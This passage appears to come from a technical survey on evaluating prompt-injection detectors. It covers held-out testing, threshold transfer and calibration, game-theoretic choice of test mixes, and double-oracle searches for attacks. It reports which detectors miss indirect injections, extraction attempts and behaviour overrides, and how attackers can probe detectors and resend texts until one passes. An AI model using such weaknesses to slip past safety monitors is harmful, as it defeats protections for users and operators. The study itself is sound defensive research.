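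*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) later made somewhat more progress by changing which activations the probe uses. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and took the activations from the end of that instruction. They tested on 13 datasets, again holding out each in turn, and ranked the attacks in every dataset against one shared pool of harmless texts so that they could compute an AUC even for datasets that contain only attacks. Averaged over the nine datasets with attacks, the instruction raised AUC by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model that was already close to the maximum. Asking the model to sort the message into meaningless classes, "A" and "B", helped about as much as naming the classes malicious and benign. David and Fomin present this as a better way to rank inputs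 and do not claim that it closes the gap.

### Whether a source is really unseen

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the detector without one dataset, which an evaluator who downloads a finished detector usually cannot do. For that evaluator, a benchmark counts as unseen only if its texts were absent from the developer's training set. Liu checked this for PIGuard, whose developers published their training data. It contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of its clean emails. The attacks in BIPIA's test half are absent, and PIGuard still catches 95.1% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 97.9% when Liu includes both halves. The small drop shows that testing on new attacks from a dataset already used in training is a weak test of how a detector handles unseen sources.

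The form of the input mattered more than whether a detector had trained on the attack text. PIGuard's training data includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short standalone prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside the tool outputs of τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector, was trained on data that included attacks planted in documents and tool responses. It had the highest detection rates on both AgentDojo (82.2%) and τ-bench (100%). Liu found no text from either benchmark's attacks in the five relevant training sources, though the search could find only exact copies. Of the 15 detectors in the study, only these two had enough published information to audit.

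Training and test data can also overlap in other ways. In *Gate AI*, a company's report on its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) point out that public collections such as BIPIA and deepset are almost certainly in the pretraining data of the models on which developers build detectors. Leaving a dataset out of fine-tuning does not remove this overlap. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the texts in the benchmark had exact copies in another dataset. All were harmless prompts, so the copies could artificially lower false-alarm rates on held-out harmless datasets but could not directly inflate detection rates.

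A held-out test can also pair unfamiliar attacks with familiar harmless prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a system prompt, and tests it by leaving one of four attack families out of training at a time. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from a random split of one pool. A classifier could do well on such a test by learning what that pool looks like and flagging everything else. The result may still reflect a real ability to detect attacks, since the four families may have a lot in common. Fomin's test has the same weakness when the held-out dataset contains only attacks, because the classifier has then trained on every purely harmless source.

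### Freezing the threshold

Retraining is impossible for most released detectors, but an evaluator can still test whether their settings carry over to new data. This is a real concern even for Fomin's probe: the best threshold for a held-out dataset varied from 0.01 to 0.73. Biswas's test of ProtectAI v2 and the two Prompt Guard 2 models, with its frozen thresholds, addresses this directly. The thresholds, which allow 1% false alarms on harmless prompts from the deepset collection, are very low, between 0.004 and 0.028. One of the five test conditions is the deepset collection itself, and another has only harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. These are the miss rates in the four conditions with attacks:

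| Detector | Standalone prompts (deepset) | Harmful content in documents | Behaviour overrides in documents | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 13.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 8.3% |

All three detectors did worst on behaviour overrides, which are instructions that change the form or language of the model's answer without adding anything harmful. A change of source cannot fully explain this, because the detectors also missed more than half of the attacks in the collection used to set the threshold. They did best on jailbreaks, which also came from a different source.

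The figures for documents rest on 60 harmful injections and 150 overrides, all from BIPIA. The 21.7% figure for the larger Prompt Guard 2 has a 95% interval from 11.7% to 33.3%. Biswas first used all of BIPIA's text attacks, and the detectors scored them about the same as clean documents. Many were innocuous requests, such as recommending a book, which a detector may be right to pass, so Biswas removed them. Otherwise, the lowest detection rate would have reflected the decision to label those requests as attacks. Two small language models with no other protection followed 41% and 43% of the remaining attacks. For ProtectAI v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2, missed attacks succeeded about as often as detected ones.

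The frozen threshold does not keep false alarms at 1% on new material. ProtectAI v2 flagged 39.7% of the clean documents. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag only 1% of them, the detector missed 98% of the harmful injections and 99% of the overrides. Its AUC on the overrides was 0.42, worse than guessing, so changing the threshold could not fix the problem. A language model acting as a judge missed 80.5% of the overrides at its frozen threshold, but its AUC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the clean documents. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks with few extra false alarms.

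### Confidence on missed attacks

Biswas also asked how confident the detectors were when they were wrong. Let $p_i$ be the score that a detector gives to attack $i$, interpreted as a probability of attack, and let $M$ be the set of attacks that score below the threshold $t$. Severity is the average confidence that these missed attacks are harmless:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} (1 - p_i).$$

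Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and attack set with at least ten misses, regardless of the miss rate. Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss an attack, they classify it as benign with near-certain confidence. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore not catch the missed attacks, because the detectors do not score them as uncertain.

Much of this constancy follows from how severity is defined, as Biswas acknowledges. A missed attack scores below $t$ by definition, so $S$ cannot be lower than $1 - t$. With a threshold of 0.004, severity has to exceed 0.996 whatever the detector does, so a severity of 0.998 is much less striking than it first appears. It is more informative to compare the scores with the threshold. Missed attacks scored between about 0.001 and 0.01 on average, which is from a half to a thirtieth of the threshold, depending on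 the case. Most misses were therefore not borderline, even relative to the detector's low threshold.

The same low scores barely show up in the usual measure of whether a detector's probabilities are trustworthy. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the texts that it scores at 0.3 are attacks. Expected calibration error sorts the $N$ test texts into bins by score and averages the discrepancies:

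$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b \right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of texts in bin $b$, $\text{conf}_b$ their average score and $\text{acc}_b$ the fraction that are attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on harmful content in documents, this pooled error was 0.062, which looks good. Computed on the attacks alone, it was 0.907.

The difference comes mostly from the number of clean documents. There were 60 attacks and 778 clean documents, so attacks made up 7.2% of the test. The attacks' average score was 0.093, which is 0.907 below the correct score of 1. If the clean documents score close to zero and fall in the same bins as the attacks, the pooled error is about 0.072 × 0.907 = 0.065, near the reported value. With one attack per thousand texts, it would be about 0.001, even if the attacks' scores stayed the same. Biswas proves more generally that,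 in a test of $N$ texts, $m$ attacks that a detector confidently misses can add at most $m/N$ to the pooled error.

This is a good reason not to use pooled calibration error as evidence of safety, but it does not mean that the 0.907 measures miscalibration in the ordinary sense. A useless detector that gave every text in this test a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated, with a pooled error of zero, yet its error on attacks alone would be 0.928. The attack-only figure shows how low the attacks score, including those that the detector catches. At its threshold of 0.004, Prompt Guard 2 caught 78% of these attacks despite their low scores.

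### What the lowest held-out score means

The lowest score in a leave-one-dataset-out test is a worst case over the simplest kind of plausible set, a finite list, which here contains the datasets that someone happened to collect. For Fomin's Llama probe, the lowest accuracy is 42.8%, on HarmBench. An evaluator who doesn't count plain harmful requests as attacks would drop HarmBench, and the lowest accuracy would then be 55.8%, on a set of multilingual jailbreaks. Excluding those jailbreaks as well would raise it to 63.1%, on BIPIA. The worst case therefore varies by about 20 points across three defensible definitions of an attack.

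Adding or dropping one benchmark can also change which detector has the better worst case. In Liu's results at a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector Wolf Defender catches 73.8% of attacks on AgentDojo, 90.8% on τ-bench and 3.5% on BIPIA. Sheltron, another detector, catches 20.1%, 95.2% and 57.2%. On the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, Wolf Defender has the better worst case, 73.8% against 20.1%. Including BIPIA lowers Wolf Defender's worst case to 3.5%, while Sheltron's stays at 20.1%.

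In Fomin's procedure, no single detector has all of these scores. Each score comes from a classifier trained without the dataset it is tested on, while the classifier a developer would release is trained on all of them. The minimum therefore describes how badly a method of building detectors can fail on a new source, not the worst-case detection rate of the released detector. Mixing the held-out rates by the formula for $D(w)$ would average over different classifiers.

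Fomin notes that the test can overstate or understate accuracy. It overstates accuracy when the datasets resemble one another, because the classifier then trains on data similar to the dataset left out. Fomin measured this effect by leaving out whole categories. When AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out of training, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For indirect injections, leaving out the whole category made almost no difference (62.3% against 61.6%), and accuracy on LLMail-Inject rose by 9.9 points. Real attacks that differ from every public dataset could be even harder to detect.

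A held-out score can be too pessimistic when the dataset is unlike anything the detector will meet in use. Goehausen and Sousa ran a leave-one-dataset-out test in which the score on one dataset, ilion-bench, fell far below the average. They attribute this to the dataset's role-playing format. That result has little bearing on the worst plausible case for a detector that reads only invoices. Conflicting labels can also lower a held-out score, because a classifier that learns one dataset's definition of prompt injection will be wrong by another's. Goehausen and Sousa check for this by looking for near-identical prompts that different public datasets label differently.

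Neither correction would make the result a measure of resistance to an adaptive attacker, as Fomin acknowledges. The probe detected 71.4% of the LLMail-Inject emails, but entrants in that challenge had adapted their attacks to get past other defences. An attacker who could query Fomin's probe could keep only the attacks it missed.

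## Choosing the test mix as a zero-sum game

Detectors often differ in which family they handle worst, so a test set that is hard for even the best detector may have to combine several families, in proportions that are not obvious. Game theory provides a well-established way to calculate these proportions, but no published detector benchmark seems to use it, so the worked example below applies it to figures that Fomin collected for another purpose.

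### The game as a linear program

Suppose each row of a table is a detector and each column an attack family. The entry $d_{if}$ is the rate at which detector $i$ flags attacks from family $f$ at a fixed threshold. The evaluator chooses the share $q_f$ of each family, and an operator then picks whichever detector scores highest on that mix. The evaluator wants this highest score to be as low as possible:

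$$V = \min_{q} \max_i \sum_f q_f d_{if}, \qquad q_f \ge 0, \quad \sum_f q_f = 1 .$$

The game is zero-sum because any gain in detection for the operator is an equal loss for the evaluator. A mix that attains the minimum is called a least favourable mix, and $V$ is called the value of the game.

The maximum inside the formula looks awkward, but an extra variable $v$, which stands for the best detector's score, turns the problem into a linear program:

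$$\text{minimise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_f q_f d_{if} \le v \ \text{ for every detector } i, \quad \sum_f q_f = 1, \quad q_f \ge 0 .$$

Standard software solves this kind of problem quickly. There is always a solution that uses no more families than there are detectors, so with three detectors and forty families, at least 37 families can have a share of zero. An evaluator can cap a family's share, or guarantee it a minimum, by adding another linear constraint.

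The operator has a similar problem if the choice of detector comes first. Suppose the operator draws a detector at random for each input, using detector $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected detection rate on family $f$ is then $\sum_i p_i d_{if}$, and the operator wants the lowest of these rates to be as high as possible:

$$\text{maximise } u \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i d_{if} \ge u \ \text{ for every family } f, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1, \quad p_i \ge 0 .$$

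John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two problems have the same answer:

$$\min_q \max_p \sum_{i,f} p_i q_f d_{if} \;=\; \max_p \min_q \sum_{i,f} p_i q_f d_{if} \;=\; V .$$

This is the minimax theorem. (Letting the operator randomise on the left-hand side changes nothing, because a random choice cannot beat the best detector on a known mix.) Half of the theorem is easy to see. If some random choice of detector guarantees a 20% detection rate on every family, then the best detector must score at least 20% on any mix. The harder half is that the operator's best guarantee equals the best detector's score on the hardest mix the evaluator can choose.

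The theorem also makes a solution easy to check. Suppose an evaluator publishes a mix on which no detector scores above $V$, along with a random choice among detectors that scores at least $V$ on every family. A reader can then confirm with simple arithmetic that neither can be improved.

### Two detectors from Fomin's table

Fomin's results by attack category also include Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter Meta model that screens conversations for unsafe content. The table below compares it with the Llama judge. "Mixed" covers four public datasets that each combine several kinds of attack. The table leaves out plain harmful requests, which contain no injection.

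| Detector | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Extraction | Mixed | Equal-weight average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 38.8% | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama as judge | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 73.8% | 43.2% | 4.4% |

With equal weights, the judge looks much better than Llama Guard. But its lowest rate for any family is 7.1%, compared with 15.2% for Llama Guard. An operator who cares only about the worst family would therefore choose Llama Guard.

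To find the least favourable mix, the evaluator can first rule out jailbreaks and mixed attacks. Both detectors catch more of these than they do of indirect injections, so shifting weight to indirect injections lowers both scores. If indirect injections make up a share $q$ of the test and extraction attempts the rest, the scores in percentage points are

$$\text{Llama Guard: } 15.2 + 12.2q, \qquad \text{judge: } 31.8 - 24.7q .$$

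Llama Guard's score rises with $q$ and the judge's falls, so the higher of the two is lowest when they are equal. They are equal at $q = 16.6/36.9$, or about 45%. With this mix of 45% indirect injections and 55% extraction attempts, both detectors score 20.7%.

An operator who uses Llama Guard with probability $p$ and the judge otherwise can expect to catch $7.1 + 20.3p$ percent of indirect injections and $31.8 - 16.6p$ percent of extraction attempts. The two rates are equal at $p = 67\%$, where both are again 20.7%. At that $p$, the operator can also expect to catch 39% of jailbreaks and 50% of mixed attacks, so 20.7% is the lowest rate for any attack family.

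The value of the game, $V$, is an upper limit on the detection rate that any one of the entered detectors can guarantee. Both detectors here have worst-case rates below $V$. Llama Guard on its own still falls to 15.2% when every attack is an extraction attempt.

The two detectors also have different false-alarm rates, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The random choice flags about 3.5% of harmless texts. Errors in the detection rates also affect the result. Fomin found that the judge, with the same prompt, caught 11.0% of another sample of indirect injections. Replacing 7.1% with that figure moves the least favourable mix to an even split and raises the game's value to 21.3%.

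### Who commits first

The minimax theorem implies that the order of moves doesn't matter if whoever goes first can mix. An operator who must instead commit to one detector can guarantee only 15.2%, by choosing Llama Guard. An evaluator who must announce a single family does best with indirect injections, but the operator can then choose Llama Guard and get 27.4%. Going first with a single choice therefore leaves either side several points worse off than mixing, which achieves 20.7%.

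On a benchmark, the evaluator usually commits first by publishing a test set, and operators then use the results to choose a detector. In deployment, the operator usually commits first and the attacker responds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, note that researchers often model the contest between a classifier and an attacker this way. They let both sides choose at once instead, which makes sense if the attacker cannot fully observe the defender's strategy. In their model, the defender's equilibrium strategy maximises the defender's lowest expected payoff, and they point out that a defender who moved first would also want such a strategy.

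Random choice protects the operator only if the attacker cannot tell which detector will read the next input. Suppose the operator draws a detector once, with the probabilities above, and the attacker finds out which one it is. The attacker then sends extraction attempts if it is Llama Guard and indirect injections if it is the judge. The operator catches 12.5% on average, less than the 15.2% guaranteed by always using Llama Guard. Drawing a new detector for every input avoids this problem for a single attempt, but an attacker who can resend a text that only one detector flags will eventually reach the other.

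An operator with both detectors could instead flag a text whenever either one does. This combination catches at least as much of each family as the better detector alone, so its lowest detection rate is at least 27.4%. Its false-alarm rate would be between 4.4% and 7.4%, depending on how often both detectors flag the same harmless texts. The combination is another detector in the game, and an evaluator who leaves it out may underestimate what the operator can achieve.

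### How a new detector changes the mix

Prompt Guard 2 catches 48.5% of the jailbreaks, 37.3% of the indirect injections, all of the extraction attempts and 54.5% of the mixed attacks. It beats Llama Guard on every family and flags only 0.4% of harmless texts. Indirect injections are its weakest family, but neither of the other detectors catches more of them. If the test contains only indirect injections, none of the three detectors can catch more than 37.3% of the attacks, and Prompt Guard 2 catches at least that share of any mix. The game's solution is therefore a test made up entirely of indirect injections, with Prompt Guard 2 as the detector, and neither side needs to randomise.

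Prompt Guard 2 would score 71.8% on the earlier mix of 45% indirect injections and 55% extraction attempts, so the mix that was least favourable for the first two detectors is easy for the third. If the evaluator caps each family's share at 50%, the new least favourable mix is half indirect injections and half jailbreaks, with a value of 42.9%.

A small change in one detector can alter the mix even more. Fomin reports two sets of results for the linear probe. At a fixed threshold of 0.9, the probe catches 59.5% of jailbreaks, 53.1% of indirect injections, 68.7% of extraction attempts and 74.9% of mixed attacks, with 3.7% false alarms. Adding it to the other three detectors raises the value to 53.1%, and the least favourable mix still consists entirely of indirect injections.

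The other results use thresholds chosen to match Llama Guard's 3.0% false-alarm rate. The probe then catches 55.6% of jailbreaks, 60.4% of indirect injections and 54.1% of extraction attempts, with no figure for mixed attacks. With these rates, the least favourable mix over the three remaining families is about 85% jailbreaks, 14% extraction attempts and 1% indirect injections, and the value is about 55%. The value has changed by only two points, but indirect injections have gone from the whole test to almost none of it. (The probe's rates are leave-one-dataset-out results, so they describe a method more than a finished detector.)

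Adding a detector never lowers the game's value, and adding an attack family, even a newly discovered one, never raises it. The mix itself follows no such simple rule. A least favourable mix is therefore meaningful only alongside the list of detectors used to compute it, and scores from two rounds with different entrants are not directly comparable. Adding a detector can also change how the others compare with each other. Llama Guard and the judge tie on the mix computed for the two of them, but Llama Guard leads by 20 points on the mix computed after Prompt Guard 2 enters.

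Llama Guard and the judge both score 20.7% because the evaluator chose the proportions that make them equal, so the tie is no evidence that they are equally good. Every detector that the operator uses with positive probability in an optimal random choice must score exactly $V$ on the least favourable mix, because if one scored less, the operator would do better against that mix by not using it. The least favourable mix therefore measures how well the whole group of detectors can do. The evaluator needs another measure to rank them, and whether the average or the minimum is better depends on how the operator will use the detector.

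Missing scores are a further problem. Fomin also tested detectors on agentic attacks, which are injections in tool responses. The judge caught 21.5% of them, but Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 have no score because their input formats cannot represent the tool descriptions. Dropping agentic attacks from the table hides this limitation. If the evaluator counts Llama Guard's missing score as zero, the value of the game with Llama Guard and the judge falls from 20.7% to 14.1%, and the least favourable mix becomes roughly half indirect injections and half agentic attacks. Zero is the right entry if the operator would have to let tool responses through unchecked, but not if there is a workable way to convert them to plain text.

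### Least favourable distributions in robust testing

The term "least favourable" comes from statistics, where it describes the distributions that are hardest to tell apart. A statistician who knows exactly how harmless texts and attacks are distributed can use a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the observed text is under each distribution. In the 1960s, Peter Huber studied what to do when each distribution is known only to lie within some set. Gül (2026), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, writes the problem as

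$$\min_{\delta} \max_{(G_0, G_1)} \big[ \pi_0 P_F(\delta, G_0) + (1-\pi_0) P_M(\delta, G_1) \big],$$

where $\delta$ is the test, $G_0$ and $G_1$ are possible distributions of harmless texts and attacks, $P_F$ and $P_M$ are the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss, and $\pi_0$ is the proportion of harmless texts. When a solution exists, it is a likelihood ratio test based on the least favourable pair of distributions.

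Huber found this pair for sets in which a small fraction of the data can come from any distribution. His test clips the likelihood ratio above and below, which limits the effect of any single observation. Huber and Volker Strassen later extended the theory to a much broader class of sets. A solution does not always exist, however, and Gül notes that it sometimes exists only if the test can make random decisions. Similarly, in the two-detector game, Llama Guard and the judge can guarantee 20.7% only in a random combination.

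A minimax result requires more than a difficult test set. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives limits on software that tries to identify AI-written essays, but explains that these are not minimax results in Huber and Strassen's sense. A minimax result would also require constructing the least favourable distributions and proving that a saddle point exists, meaning a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own choice. In the detector game, the least favourable mix and the operator's random choice form such a pair.

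Unlike the detector game, robust testing usually considers every possible test, so its least favourable distributions depend only on the sets of distributions and the relative weight given to each type of error, not on which detectors were entered. Calculating them for prompt injection would require a usable mathematical description of the possible attack texts and harmless texts, which an evaluator does not have. The detector game needs only a table of measured rates, but its solution applies only to the detectors in that table.

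### Attackers with their own objectives

In the detector game, the imagined attacker cares only about avoiding detection. Real attackers may also care about what an attack gains them. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, include this in a game between an attacker and a defender. An attack $v$ gives the attacker a reward $R(v)$, minus a fixed cost $c_d$ if the defender detects it:

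$$U^A = R(v) - c_d \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ detected}] .$$

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also loses from false alarms, so their objectives are not exact opposites. Dritsoula and colleagues criticise the usual zero-sum assumption as too pessimistic, but they show that their game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. This is because the attacker cannot change the loss from false alarms, which depends on the defender's classifier and the behaviour of ordinary users.

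They also find that the defender generally has to randomise, because an attacker who knew of a fixed classifier could adapt to it. The defender needs only classifiers that flag everything whose reward to the attacker exceeds some threshold, and picks that threshold at random. With $n$ possible attacks, this reduces the number of classifiers to consider from $2^n$ to $n+1$. The attacker tries to resemble ordinary users, but uses only the more rewarding attacks.

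This model assumes that the attacker receives the reward even if the attack is detected, which limits its use for prompt injection. Dritsoula and colleagues say that the assumption suits malicious apps, since an app can make money before a store removes it, but not a spam filter that stops the user from ever seeing the message. It is equally unsuitable for an injection detector that blocks a text before the language model reads it. Roussillon and Loiseau remove this assumption by allowing separate payoffs for detected and undetected attacks. They also allow for a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants, and the defender still tries to maximise the lowest expected payoff.

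An evaluator can account for the harm from different attacks by replacing detection rates with expected losses. If a missed attack from family $f$ does harm $h_f$, the entry for detector $i$ becomes $h_f(1-d_{if})$. The evaluator then looks for the mix that makes the smallest loss among the detectors as large as possible. With equal harms, Llama Guard and the judge give the same 45/55 mix as before. But if a missed indirect injection does at least 1.17 times as much harm as any other miss, the least favourable mix consists entirely of indirect injections, and Llama Guard is the better choice. Few operators could estimate relative harm precisely enough to know whether it reaches that threshold.

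### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a similar game for evaluating AI systems in general. Their method, Nash averaging, starts with a table of agents (the systems under test) and tasks. One player chooses a distribution over agents, and the other chooses the hardest distribution over tasks. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the weights most evenly. Each agent's final score is its average over the tasks, weighted by the equilibrium distribution over tasks.

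Their main concern is that duplicated tasks can distort an ordinary average. They give an example with three agents and three tasks, then add a fourth task that is almost the same as the third:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Near-copy of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

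Adding the near-copy task moves agent A from first place to last and agent C from last to first. Solving the game for the original three tasks gives about 70% of the weight to task 1 and 30% to task 3. With these weights, agents A and C tie at 85.06, just ahead of B at 85. Adding the near-copy doesn't change these scores because the solution gives it no weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this invariance always holds for exact copies, and that the highest-entropy solution divides the original weight equally among the copies. This is useful for a detector benchmark, where the same attacks might appear under several names. In the two-detector example, adding four more copies of the indirect-injection column would be enough to put Llama Guard ahead of the judge on an equal-weight average. But the value of the game would remain 20.7%, and indirect injections would still make up 45% of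 the least favourable mix.

Despite this invariance, the value of the game still depends on how attack families are defined. Splitting a family into an easy half and a hard half can lower the value, because the halves are not copies of each other. This matters in practice for Fomin's categories, because the probe's performance varies more between datasets in the same category than between categories.

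Invariance to copies also doesn't make the mix stable. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a small change in the table can make the equilibrium jump even when it has little effect on what the players can gain. In one of their examples, with three agents competing against one another, the equilibrium switches at a critical point from weighting two agents equally to putting all its weight on one. The sudden switch from indirect injections to jailbreaks in the detector example is the same kind of effect.

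They also applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting human players as one agent. Humans tied for first place with the best programs. From this they suggested that programs had not yet outperformed humans, and that the usual average favoured programs because the collection contained too many games that suited them. The tie itself is weak evidence, because all agents with positive weight must tie. But it does show that on some mix of games, no program beats the human score.

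Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the agents and tasks in the table, that the user no longer controls the weights, and that the method's adversarial perspective does not suit every purpose.

### Objections from voting theory

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, raise three main objections to Nash averaging. The first is that it needs scores that are comparable across tasks. On raw Atari scores, it would put all the weight on a skiing game because that game has very large negative scores. The evaluator has to rescale the scores first to get a sensible answer.

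The second objection is that the method discards most of the data. In a test with eight agents and 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight. On AgentBench, a collection of eight tasks for language models, only two tasks received any weight, and web shopping received 86.5% of it. Web shopping was the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 ended up tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

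Their third objection is that the result depends too much on which agents are included. When Lanctot and colleagues added human scores and an agent that played at random to the eight Atari agents, four games again received weight, but only one of them was among the original four. They also question whether invariance to copied tasks is desirable, because it prevents an evaluator from giving a task more weight by repeating it.

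Their alternative treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combines the rankings with a voting rule. This avoids comparing scores between tasks, and the user can decide how much each task's vote should count. They favour a rule called maximal lotteries. For every pair of agents, the evaluator counts how many tasks rank each one higher, and the difference becomes a payoff in another zero-sum game. The solution to this game is a probability distribution over the winning agents. Maximal lotteries therefore also use game theory, but no opponent selects the tasks, and every task's vote still counts.

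If each of the four attack categories counts as one vote, the judge beats Llama Guard three to one, and Prompt Guard 2 beats Llama Guard four to none. The judge and Prompt Guard 2 tie at two each, so maximal lotteries cannot separate them. A ranking leaves out the size of each lead, so the judge's 11.5-point lead on jailbreaks counts as much as Prompt Guard 2's 68.2-point lead on extraction attempts.

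When plain harmful requests are restored as a fifth category, the judge wins the vote outright, beating each rival three to two. Yet it misses 93% of indirect injections and raises eleven times as many false alarms as Prompt Guard 2. Adding the category lowers the value of the zero-sum game over detection rates only from 37.3% to 37.2%. Lanctot and colleagues recognise that using only rankings discards potentially useful information about the size of differences. Voting may be a reasonable way to find a good all-round detector, but it doesn't show how low the detection rate might fall.

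The objection that scores are not comparable is weaker for detectors than for Atari games. Detection rates already share a scale from 0% to 100%, and an evaluator can compare them fairly if the detectors have the same false-alarm rate. The evaluator would still have to judge how attack families differ in harm.

Leaving out easy families is reasonable when the goal is to find the worst case. An evaluator who wants every family represented can require a minimum share. With at least 10% from each of the four families, the least favourable mix for Llama Guard and the judge is 10% jailbreaks, 54% indirect injections, 26% extraction attempts and 10% mixed attacks, and both score 25.5%. Such limits also give the user back some control over the weights.

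The mix's dependence on which detectors are entered is harder to fix. Publishing a fixed list of detectors makes the calculation reproducible, but better detectors will eventually make the mix out of date. Ranking each detector by its own lowest detection rate over the plausible set, at a common false-alarm rate, is safer because that rate does not change when another detector enters.

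## Searching for new attacks against a given detector

A table of detection rates covers only attack families that somebody has already collected and measured. If a detector misses a kind of attack that no dataset contains, no weighting of the families in the table will expose the weakness. To find it, the evaluator has to search for new attacks against that detector.

### The double-oracle loop

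Game theory has a standard procedure for games with too many strategies to list. It is the double-oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, according to *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022). An oracle here is any method that finds a player's best reply to what the opponent is currently doing. An evaluator could apply the algorithm to detectors as follows:

1. Start with the detectors and attack families already in the table, and solve the game with the linear program. This gives a least favourable mix, the operator's best random choice of detector, and the value $v$.
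2. Search for an attack that this random choice catches less often than $v$.
3. Check that the attack is valid, by the conditions for the plausible set.
4. Run the attack on every detector in the table and add the results as a new column.
5. Solve the game again, and repeat until the search finds nothing that lowers the value.

Fomin's figures for Llama Guard and the Llama judge show how the loop behaves. Suppose the evaluator at first knows only about jailbreaks and mixed attacks, and each search covers all four of Fomin's categories.

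| Round | Families in the table | Least favourable mix | Value | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jailbreaks, mixed | All jailbreaks | 60.0% | Judge catches 7.1% of indirect injections |
| 2 | Indirect injections added | All indirect injections | 27.4% | Llama Guard catches 15.2% of extraction attempts |
| 3 | Extraction attempts added | 45% indirect, 55% extraction | 20.7% | Nothing below 20.7% |

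In round 1 the operator would use only the judge, so the search looks for the attacks the judge handles worst. Adding indirect injections makes the operator switch to Llama Guard, and the next search finds the attacks Llama Guard handles worst. By round 3 the operator mixes the two detectors, and neither remaining attack family does better against that mixture.

The algorithm also has an oracle for the operator, which looks for a detector that does better on the current mix. In the example, it would find Prompt Guard 2, which raises the value to 37.3%. A developer who retrains a detector after each round is carrying out this step, though a benchmark with a fixed list of entrants can skip it.

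The new column should hold a group of attacks, because a single text that gets past every detector would bring the value to zero. The column is more informative if it records how often each detector catches attacks found by running the same search in many scenarios, such as different user requests and attacker goals. Attacks found by searching against one detector may be easy for another to catch, so step 4 tests them on every detector.

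The validity check matters more here than for a collected dataset, because a search exploits any error in how the evaluator scores success. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe an automated attacker that scored highly by exploiting a known quirk of language models, in a way that had no bearing on the defence's strength. They reviewed all their successful attacks by hand. In their competition for human attackers, the automatic check sometimes failed, and human judges ruled on appeals.

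### Why text search gives no guarantee

When both players have a finite number of strategies and both oracles are exact, the loop must end. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) explains that every round adds at least one new strategy, and eventually none are left to add. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) states that the loop has converged when both oracles return only strategies already in the table, because neither player can then gain by using a strategy outside it.

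In the worst case the algorithm has to add every strategy, although *Anytime PSRO* notes that in many games it stops early. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) covers a version for infinite games, where strategies such as positions or quantities vary continuously. A best reply always exists because the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary quantities) and the payoff is continuous. The algorithm ends with an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by switching strategies.

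Attack texts fit neither case well. The number of texts of limited length is finite but far too large to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are $10^{100}$ different texts of only 20 tokens. The payoff also does not vary smoothly. Nasr and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to improve an attack step by step. A practical search may therefore find a good attack, but it cannot guarantee that the attack is the best one.

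The algorithm can still run with approximate oracles. A variant called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, replaces the exact best reply with one found by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. When PSRO finds no gain, this doesn't prove that the game is solved, as it would with an exact search, because the approximate search may have missed a better reply.

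The loss affects only one side of the estimate. Let $p_i$ be the operator's current probability of using detector $i$, $d_i(x)$ the rate at which that detector catches attack $x$, and $V$ the value of the full game with every valid attack included and the detectors held fixed. Then

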